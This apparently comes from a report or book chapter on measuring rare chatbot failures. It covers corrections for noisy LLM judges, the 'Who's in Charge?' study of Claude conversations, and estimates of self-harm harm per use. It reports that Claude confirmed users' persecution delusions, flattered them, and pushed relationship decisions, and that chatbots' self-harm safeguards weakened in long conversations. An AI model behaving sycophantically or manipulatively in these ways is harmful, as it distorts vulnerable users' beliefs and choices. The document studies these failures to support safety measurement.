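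*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the flag rate is 0.10899%, so the formula gives (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, which is correct.

The estimate is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, but the analyst assumes it is 0.09%. The estimate becomes (0.10899% − 0.09%) / (90% − 0.09%), or about 0.021%, which is twice the true value. If the analyst assumes 0.11%, the estimate is negative. The formula subtracts one small number from another that is nearly equal, so a slight error in either has a large effect on the difference.

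To measure the false-positive rate precisely enough (to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence), the team would have to check nearly 400,000 harmless conversations by hand. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work, and the team can estimate the number of failures from it without knowing the false-positive rate. If reviewers read 500 of the 10,899 flagged conversations, they should find about 41 real failures. Allowing for chance, this implies that between about 640 and 1,160 of all the flags are real. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives a total of roughly 700 to 1,300 failures.

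For common problems, the correction makes little difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimates how many add-ons for AI agents have security weaknesses. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and a check on 200 add-ons gave a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected figure was 26.5%, because the missed weaknesses and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. The same false-positive rate would make the classifier almost useless for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and in the dangerous-advice example it is more than nine tenths of the measured prevalence.

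Low recall can also hide a failure entirely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of transaction agents. The model found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one case it flagged nothing. If the flag rate is zero, the formula can't give a prevalence above zero, however many failures the judge has missed. A dashboard that shows few or no failures may therefore mean only that the classifier doesn't recognise them.

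A team also has to remeasure the judge's error rates when the product changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that error rates measured on one model's output apply to another's only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. An update might lead a chatbot to give the same bad advice in a more careful tone. The judge's recall could then fall, and the dashboard would show an improvement that hadn't happened.

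### The failures that nobody flagged

The estimate of 700 to 1,300 failures depends on a recall of 90%. Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many failures the classifier missed among the 9,989,101 conversations it did not flag. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of these conversations at random and find no failures.

If a random sample of n records contains no bad ones, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the share of bad records at about 3/n. When the true share is p, the chance that all n records are good is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so any larger share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For small p, the chance is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 5%, pn is about 3 at the bound, which gives p as about 3/n.

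For 5,000 clean records, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Among 9,989,101 conversations, that allows for almost 6,000 missed failures. The real number in the example is 100, but the reviewers can't know that. If the classifier had missed 6,000 failures, its recall would be 13% instead of 90%, and the total would be about 6,900 instead of 1,000. To lower the bound to 1,000 missed failures, the reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a failure.

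The rule also assumes that the records are a random sample and that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If reviewers miss half the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

A small validation set also can't show that a label's error rate is low. To develop each of their labels, Shao and colleagues compared a model's answers with their own on ten conversations. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the team revised the instructions until they agreed on all ten. Even ten correct answers on new conversations would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26% (calculated exactly, because 3/n is too rough for so few records). The team's result is weaker evidence than that, because they had used the same ten conversations to revise the instructions. Labels like these may be good enough for friction that occurs in half of all conversations, but they haven't been tested well enough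 to count something that occurs in one in a thousand.

Reviewers can find more failures with the same effort if they sample risky items more often. Dobi and colleagues use separate safety models to score each item's risk, and they raise the chance of selection for riskier items. When they calculate the estimate, an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of between 6 and 11.

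Weighting a sample too heavily by risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very heavy weighting made the margin of error almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because violations with low scores rarely entered the sample and each one that did had a large effect on the estimate. New kinds of chatbot failure are likely to get low scores because nobody has trained a safety model to recognise them, so reviewers should always check some conversations that look harmless.

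Pinterest's results also support using more than one source. Its prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with the violations that users reported and staff confirmed, so counting those reports would have been a poor substitute for measuring prevalence.

### Counting disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study how often Claude might distort people's understanding of reality or of their own values, a harm that rarely appears in incident reports. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

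Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their picture of reality. It might press them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, which would distort their value judgement. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view, which would distort their action.

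A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. They rated each type as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

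The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. Anthropic reports rates of severe potential of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. At 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and colleagues use for scale, the severe rate for reality distortion would mean about 76,000 conversations a day.

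#### How far to trust the rates

The sample is so large that random sampling error is a minor problem. A rate of 1 in 1,300 corresponds to more than 1,100 conversations in the sample, which gives a margin of error of about 6% of that rate. Classifier mistakes are a bigger worry, and the published error bars don't include them.

To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and 96% to within one level. The 96% figure would count a moderate case rated severe as agreement, but this is a serious error when severe cases are rare. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, about five times as often as severe. If the model rated even a tenth of moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe count. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule this out.

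Other errors lower the count. When the team ran both models on 5,000 conversations users had rated, the first model discarded about 12% of those the second classified as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues describe the study as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement. Its rates are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates for the Claude models people were using in late 2025.

Comparisons between topics are probably more reliable, because the differences are large. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of conversations about software. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate would fall if programmers used Claude more, even if its advice about relationships stayed the same.

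#### What the conversations looked like

Sharma and colleagues grouped descriptions of the moderate and severe conversations. In one group with severe reality distortion, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. They offered technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. Claude flattered users by agreeing with them much more often than it invented things, and the distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

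In the conversations about value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users whether to leave. In the conversations about actions, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to people they were dating, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait first. These two patterns usually stayed stable instead of escalating. In all three kinds of conversation, most users had asked for what they got and seldom objected.

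Some users seemed to have acted on the advice. The team found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. One group of users sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

The descriptions also revealed a mistake that the counts could not show. The scale for treating the AI as an authority was meant to find users who submitted to Claude, but one of the groups contained users who instead made Claude call them "Master". The classifier had presumably flagged the language of hierarchy regardless of who was in charge.

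Still, a description of a group can't replace a case study. The model that writes it combines many conversations without quoting them, and Sharma and colleagues found that the descriptions weren't always faithful to the transcripts. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so their study could not have shown a change like the one in Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, which took place over months and many conversations.

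### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of safety

Many companies track how often users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with these buttons. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations at the moderate or severe level had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

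When users seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it, the share of positive ratings fell below the average for both actions and value judgements. The result for value judgements is weak because the team had found no true example to test that classifier on. Users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still rated the conversation well. This makes sense, since someone who still holds the false belief has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

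Users didn't rate the harmful conversations below average, which suggests that they didn't find the harm both obvious and unpleasant. The ratings can't show that users liked the harmful part, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and people who rate conversations aren't typical users. Users might also have been even happier with a better answer.

A rising satisfaction score is therefore no evidence that a chatbot has become safer. An update that makes a chatbot agree with users more readily could increase both the score and this kind of harm. Training models on such ratings might even reinforce the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, which is meant to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, selecting the highest-scoring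 answers made little difference to how often such answers occurred.

Trends in rated conversations are also hard to interpret. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about simple errors as the models improved, which would raise the share of all other rated conversations.

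Ratings are still useful if analysts don't average them across all conversations. A team can compare ratings within each risk level and look more closely at any group of conversations where risk and ratings are both high. It can also ask some users to rate the conversation again a few weeks later, when those who acted on it, for example by sending a message or ending a relationship, know how it turned out.

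## Estimating harm per use: chatbots and self-harm

Analysts outside an AI company can't sample its conversations, so many of them count incidents instead. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's monitor of AI news for cases in the United States where a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. A reader might conclude that chatbots had become almost ten times as dangerous. But the number of recorded incidents depends on three things at once:

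recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harm that someone records

Suppose that chatbot use triples and journalists report twice the share of cases they did before. The number of reported cases would grow sixfold even if the chatbots' behavior didn't change. If the chatbots also became half as likely to respond badly, the number would still triple.

The number of reports can jump for reasons unrelated to the technology. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. A database that gave each suit its own entry would gain eight entries from one joint decision.

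### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues first ask how many risk events occur in a given timeframe among a given subject with a given opportunity for harm. In their chatbot example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The wording of the question determines what counts as harm and as exposure. An analyst interested in injuries to teenagers would have to change both, and might get a different answer.

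The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two consecutive periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics
3. a plausible range from experts
4. abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

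The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases usually provide only a lower limit on harm, since true harm can't be less than recorded harm.

Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use. Its trend and the trend in exposure together place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
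| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

An escalating pattern needs urgent attention. In a concentrating pattern, fewer people are exposed but each faces more danger, so they may need targeted protection. The term "mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because total harm still grows if use rises faster than harm per use falls.

A question is unclassifiable if the evidence can't establish both trends. Three of the paper's five worked examples are unclassifiable: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For deliberate attacks, the main obstacle is measuring exposure, because nobody counts failed attempts. The firmest result is for driverless cars, because companies must report crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per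 million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

Comparing two periods cancels out constant errors. If a database records 1% of all cases every year, twice as many entries means twice as much harm. The comparison no longer works if that share changes, which is likely after a widely reported lawsuit.

### What OpenAI has published

Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement of harm or exposure for the chatbot question. They relied mainly on figures OpenAI published in October 2025, including its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because the message figure uses a broader definition and one person may send hundreds of messages.

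The estimated 65% reduction in undesired responses about self-harm and suicide in real traffic comes from the same publication. OpenAI warns that its classifiers have to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of these rare cases, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. The clinicians who rated responses agreed on what counts as a bad response only 71% to 77% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of ratings a classifier had no shared answer to reproduce.

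Prevalence estimates can vary greatly with the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran one classifier on 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. When they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, the prevalence was 0.21%. When they counted any conversation that touched on mental health, it was 4.90%, or 23 times as high. The higher figure is also doubtful because the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations in a validation sample. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for nearly all of the 4.90%.

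Later company figures mostly describe use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, so exposure was still growing. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported the company's October statement that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. These figures don't show how many teenagers were in distress or how the chatbot answered them.

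Other companies' users are harder to study. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the gap in knowledge to the industry's secrecy. The article notes that Google claims more than 750 million active users for its chatbot Gemini. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

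### What the lawsuits added

OpenAI's percentages each cover one week, but the court filings can cover months. The Raine complaint describes how one user went from asking homework questions to having hundreds of chats a day. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people in the best-known cases had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. A mother alleges in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

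These claims come from one side, and the courts have not yet settled them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits against the company by December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are in court partly to find out whether the law can hold a developer responsible for such deaths.

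The longer these conversations are, the more likely they are to contain a harmful reply. If each reply had, for illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 1% in a conversation with 10 replies and about 63% in one with 1,000.

The risk per reply may also rise as a conversation goes on. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises and acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In the typical sequence it described, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. According to OpenAI, this happens because parts of the model's safety training can degrade as the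 exchange grows. OpenAI was also still researching how to make the model respond properly when a user mentions suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

An average over all responses can hide failures in long conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of conversations about suicide are short and chatbots handle 5% of them badly, while the other 1% are very long and chatbots handle half of them badly. An update then cuts the failure rate in short conversations to 1.4% and leaves the rate in long ones unchanged. The overall failure rate falls by 65%, the same reduction that OpenAI reported, but people in the long conversations are no safer. OpenAI tested long conversations separately and reported good results, so this example does not describe its update, but it does show why OpenAI needed the separate test.

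Some facts about a case are not in the logs. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Even if OpenAI's records contain everything she typed, they couldn't establish that nobody else knew.

Lawsuits and news stories cannot show how common such sequences are, because someone who received a bad answer in a short chat and came to no harm would have little reason to call a lawyer or a journalist. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, describes reports of rare but severe crises after intensive use.

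### The estimate, step by step

To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them are in the United States. They scaled this up to include other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

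They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any given week, which gives about 365,000 users a week for December 2025. Adding up the months gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, so exposure tripled.

To estimate harm, they needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They inferred from OpenAI's published results that this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after the update). The paper gives annual totals, so the split within 2025 in this table was recalculated from the paper's inputs.

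| Period | Conversations (millions) | Assumed share with undesired responses | Undesired responses (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 | 8% | 0.3 |
| All of 2025 | 12.0 | 33% | 4.0 |

Undesired responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per use fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56, of its earlier level. (The paper inverts the fraction as 3/1.7 but gives nearly the right result.) Because exposure rose and harm per use fell, the trajectory is mitigating.

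Mengesha and colleagues judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random combinations of estimates within those limits. The resulting weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The 58.6% for mitigating is a deliberately cautious score, lower than the probability that chatbots became safer per use. Under the paper's assumptions, that probability is about 82%, and the probability that they became more harmful per use is about 14%. The method takes the difference, about 69%, as the total weight for all four trajectories and assigns the rest to unclassifiable. It then divides the 69% among the trajectories in proportion to their original probabilities, which gives mitigating its 58.6%. The 95% range for harm per use in 2025 is wide, from about 0.18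 to 1.7 times its 2024 level.

### Which assumptions matter

The fall in harm per use comes entirely from the assumed failure rates of 60%, 20% and 8%. The paper estimates harm by multiplying estimated exposure by a failure rate, so an error in the number of users or in the 0.15% changes harm and exposure by about the same proportion and cancels out when one is divided by the other. An error in the failure rates would remain in the result. The paper also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though both estimates use the same exposure figures.

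These percentages appear to come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. On one set about self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 gave compliant responses 77% of the time and the October version 91%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On two other self-harm tests it reports, the failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11% between the same two versions. Both the failure rate and the size of the improvement therefore depend on the test.

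*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of another chatbot, built for mental-health support, suggests that test results can differ widely from real use. The chatbot gave harmful or enabling responses to between 0.4% and 11.27% of test prompts about suicide and self-harm, depending on the test. In more than 20,000 real conversations, reviewers found three mentions of self-harm that hadn't triggered a crisis intervention, or 0.38% of the conversations that an automatic judge had flagged. The comparison is rough, because the tests and the review defined failure differently and the review could miss failures in conversations that the judge hadn't flagged. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes the app. Still, if ordinary conversations are similarly easier to handle than the tests, the totals of 2.4 and 4 million could be many times too high.

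If the tests overstate failure rates by the same factor in both years, the trend does not change. For example, if the true rates were all a tenth of those in the table, there would be 240,000 undesired responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and harm per use would still fall to 0.56. The trend would change only if the tests overstated one model's failures more than another's.

There is some evidence that they do. The table implies that the October model gave 87% fewer undesired responses than the model in use before August. But when clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found only 52% fewer. OpenAI claimed that the August model gave over 25% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies generally, whereas the table implies 67% fewer.

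With 25% and 52% in the calculation, harm per use falls to about 0.76 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56, and undesired responses grow by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 1.7. Under the paper's allowances for error, the weight for "mitigating" drops from 58.6% to about 25%, and "unclassifiable" becomes the leading result at about 64%. The direction stays the same, but the case for it is much weaker. However, OpenAI's figure from real traffic, a 65% reduction between August and October, is close to the 60% the table assumes for those months.

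Mengesha and colleagues applied the 60% figure from January 2024, but they had no data for models older than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. Their estimate of the improvement since 2024 is therefore too low if the earlier models were worse, and too high if they were better.

#### A constant 0.15%

Errors in prevalence affect the estimates of both total harm and exposure. OpenAI measured the 0.15% in late 2025 among its own users worldwide, but the estimate applies it to US users of every chatbot over two years. ChatGPT's audience grew about sixfold in that time, and early users may have differed from later ones. If the true prevalence had been 0.25% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, there would have been about 4 million undesired responses in both years, and total harm would not have risen. A prevalence of 0.45% in 2024 would have kept exposure flat.

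Different chatbots also attract different people. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. It has far fewer users than ChatGPT but is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate estimates for teenagers and for users of platforms like Character.AI, because an average dominated by ChatGPT could hide a rising risk in either group.

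The estimate also counts weekly users rather than conversations. Someone who discusses suicide in ten different weeks therefore counts ten times toward the 0.15%, while someone who discusses it five times in one week counts once. The question covers anyone who seeks support about self-harm, but OpenAI's figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it probably misses many relevant users.

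#### Responses are not injuries

OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it doesn't fully meet the company's standard. That may include a sympathetic answer that leaves out a helpline as well as one that encourages suicide. The count of 4 million undesired responses therefore doesn't establish how many people came to harm, and minor faults could become less common without any change in the worst ones. The estimate also doesn't subtract any harm that chatbots prevented, which Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would have to do.

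#### What happened within the year

Comparing whole years also hides a reversal during 2025. Based on the paper's inputs, undesired responses averaged about 200,000 a month in 2024, rose to more than 600,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 125,000 in December. The claim that total harm was increasing is correct for 2025 as a whole, but by December the monthly total was below its 2024 average. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period. A company deciding whether its latest safeguards were enough would learn more from the monthly figures, if it trusted the failure rates behind them.

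### Why the incident databases do not confirm the estimate

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database. A language model found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Some entries describe many cases, so the model also estimated how many instances of harm each one contained. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

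Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concern individual people. Of the other six, three report safety tests in which researchers prompted chatbots to respond badly, and three are general accounts: a warning from the American Psychological Association, an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm, and OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The last two account for almost all of the increase.

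The paper describes the database results as "directionally consistent" with its main estimate, but both include OpenAI's statistic, so they aren't independent. The main estimate takes its 0.15% from that statistic, and the database includes it because journalists reported it. If OpenAI's classifier had flagged twice as many people by mistake, both numbers would have been too high. The statistic also doesn't belong in a lower limit for harm, because it counts users in distress, not bad responses.

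The comparison violates the paper's own procedure for reading a trend from a database. That procedure requires at least three full matches in each period, and 2024 had two.

Counting only individual cases gives two in 2024 and six in 2025. These numbers are too small to show whether harm per use changed, even though the threefold rise matches the estimated growth in exposure. Even if chance were the only source of error, the counts would be compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a thirtyfold increase in the expected number of cases. Publicity makes the comparison even less reliable.

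The OECD's counts also fell after Mengesha and colleagues removed general accounts and duplicates, from 8 entries to one individual case for 2024 and from 77 to three for 2025. Most of the apparent tenfold increase came from repeated coverage and articles about chatbots in general.

### Evidence from later tests

Evidence from real conversations is still scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes 29 articles on the use of chatbots for mental-health support. Of these, 18 tested chatbots with prepared questions or scenarios, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots.

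The best independent support for a fall in harm per use also comes from tests. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 AI model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and directed users to human support more often than older models did. They were still willing to help with creative writing about suicide, even when details suggested that the user might be writing about themselves.

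Because every model faced the same simulated users, a change in who uses chatbots can't explain the improvement. Transluce also used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. But it could access the older models only through the developer API, so they may have behaved differently in the apps that people used. The results also don't measure how often real users encounter the remaining failures.

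Other tests are less favourable. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research which found that chatbots recognise distress well but frequently fail to refer people to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parents' accounts received no alerts.

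OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that the only accounts to produce any alerts had built up weeks of sensitive conversations. If so, the alerts may work differently in a teenager's first crisis than after months of confiding in ChatGPT, and a test of one situation is weak evidence about the other.

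## Choosing which cases to study in depth

Estimates and tests can show that a chatbot fails, but someone has to read conversations closely to learn how. In the earlier example of a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice, the classifier flagged 10,899 of 10 million conversations. If studying one conversation closely takes two working days, one investigator would need about 87 years to study all the flagged conversations, and a small team might only have time for twenty of them.

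Investigators who choose cases freely will tend to choose vivid ones. Suppose 900 of the flags are real failures, of which 20 involve lurid role-play and 880 are wrong medicine doses given in a calm tone. A team that reads the 20 most striking cases may see only role-play, and its recommendations may do nothing about the dosing errors, which make up about 98% of the failures.

Reading only failures misleads the team about their causes, even if it picks them fairly. Suppose the chatbot was drawing on its memory of earlier conversations in 16 of 20 failures. If 80% of all conversations use memory, conversations with memory are as likely to fail as the rest. If 20% use it, conversations with memory are 16 times as likely to fail, and if 95% use it, they are only about a fifth as likely. To find out which is true, the team also has to look at conversations that went well.

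Random choice avoids both mistakes but works badly for small numbers of cases. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and 500 of five cases from a population whose values ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. Both sets of samples were right on average, but the sample averages had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.009 for the large samples and 0.128 for the small ones, so any one sample of five could be well off. Small random samples are even less useful for studying rare failures. Twenty random conversations would have a 0.2% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and twenty random flags would include fewer than two real failures on average.

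### Seven rules for choosing cases

Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing cases deliberately, by a stated rule. They describe seven rules, most of which use a statistical model of the whole population to decide which cases to study. Their example is the relationship between a country's wealth and how democratic it is.

For a chatbot, suppose that a language model has scored the replies in 10,000 conversations from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous), and that a score of 50 or more counts as a failure. The team suspects that long conversations go wrong more often, so it fits a straight line to the data (all these numbers are illustrative):

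expected score = 5 + 0.05 × number of messages

A conversation's residual is its actual score minus the score expected from the line.

A typical case has a residual near zero. A 200-message conversation that scores 16 is typical, because its expected score is 15. Analysts read typical cases to learn how a known relationship works. OpenAI says that safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer, so an analyst could check whether the replies in a typical long conversation got worse gradually or were poor from the start. Many conversations will be almost equally close to the line, so the analyst can pick among them at random.

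Deviant cases have large residuals. One might be a 10-message conversation that scores 90 when the line gives 5.5, and another an 800-message conversation that scores 2 when the line gives 45. Something other than length must explain them, and the analyst reads them to find out what. In Seawright and Gerring's example, Cuba and Singapore are among eight countries that are far less democratic than their wealth would predict. Adding the missing factor to the model should move the case towards its expected value. If it doesn't, the explanation probably applies to that case alone.

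An extreme case is far from the average on a single measure, whatever the line predicts. Analysts measure the distance in standard deviations:

extremity = |value − average| / standard deviation

If conversations average 20 messages with a standard deviation of 40, one with 1,000 messages is 24.5 standard deviations above the average. If its score is 55, as expected, it is extreme but not deviant. Extreme cases suit an open-ended search, when the team has no firm idea of the cause. The team can choose the most dangerous replies, which are extreme in the outcome, or the longest conversations, which are extreme in the suspected cause and may have gone well. Seawright and Gerring warn against treating extreme cases as representative. The analyst has to keep comparing them with ordinary ones.

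With the diverse rule, the analyst picks at least one case from each important category. For a measure such as conversation length, the analyst picks cases with high and low values and perhaps a middle one. To cover several factors at once, the analyst can build a table, for example with topics as rows and age groups as columns, and draw a conversation at random from each cell. The categories can also be different routes to the same failure. A chatbot might give a dangerous dose because the user kept pressing it, because it misread a unit or because a web page it consulted was wrong. A diverse set doesn't reproduce the proportions of real traffic, since a rare route gets as many cases as a common one.

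Influential cases are those that change the overall result most. Leverage measures how much a case could move the fitted line if its outcome were unusual, and Cook's distance measures how far the estimates would move if the analyst deleted the case. Seawright's 2025 teaching slides, *Case Selection*, give a Cook's distance of 1 or more as the usual sign of substantial influence. Analysts study these cases to check that a finding doesn't rest on a few odd or faulty records.

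According to Seawright and Gerring, a single case will rarely have much effect on the overall result in a population of more than 1,000, but a related group can. For a chatbot, the group might be thousands of conversations from one business customer's app. In incident data, a few entries can have a large effect. Two general reports produced almost all of the apparent increase in the AI Incident Database's entries about chatbots and self-harm, so an analyst looking for influential entries would have started with those two.

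The most-similar rule requires at least two cases that are alike in every measured respect except the suspected cause. Analysts can find them by statistical matching, but exact matches are rare when there are many characteristics, so they often match on a propensity score, which is the estimated likelihood that a case had the suspected cause, given its other characteristics. Seawright and Gerring pair Costa Rica with Benin, which have nearly the same score in a deliberately crude model but very different incomes. To study the effect of memory, a team could pair two conversations about the same medicine, with the same model version and similar users, where only one used memory.

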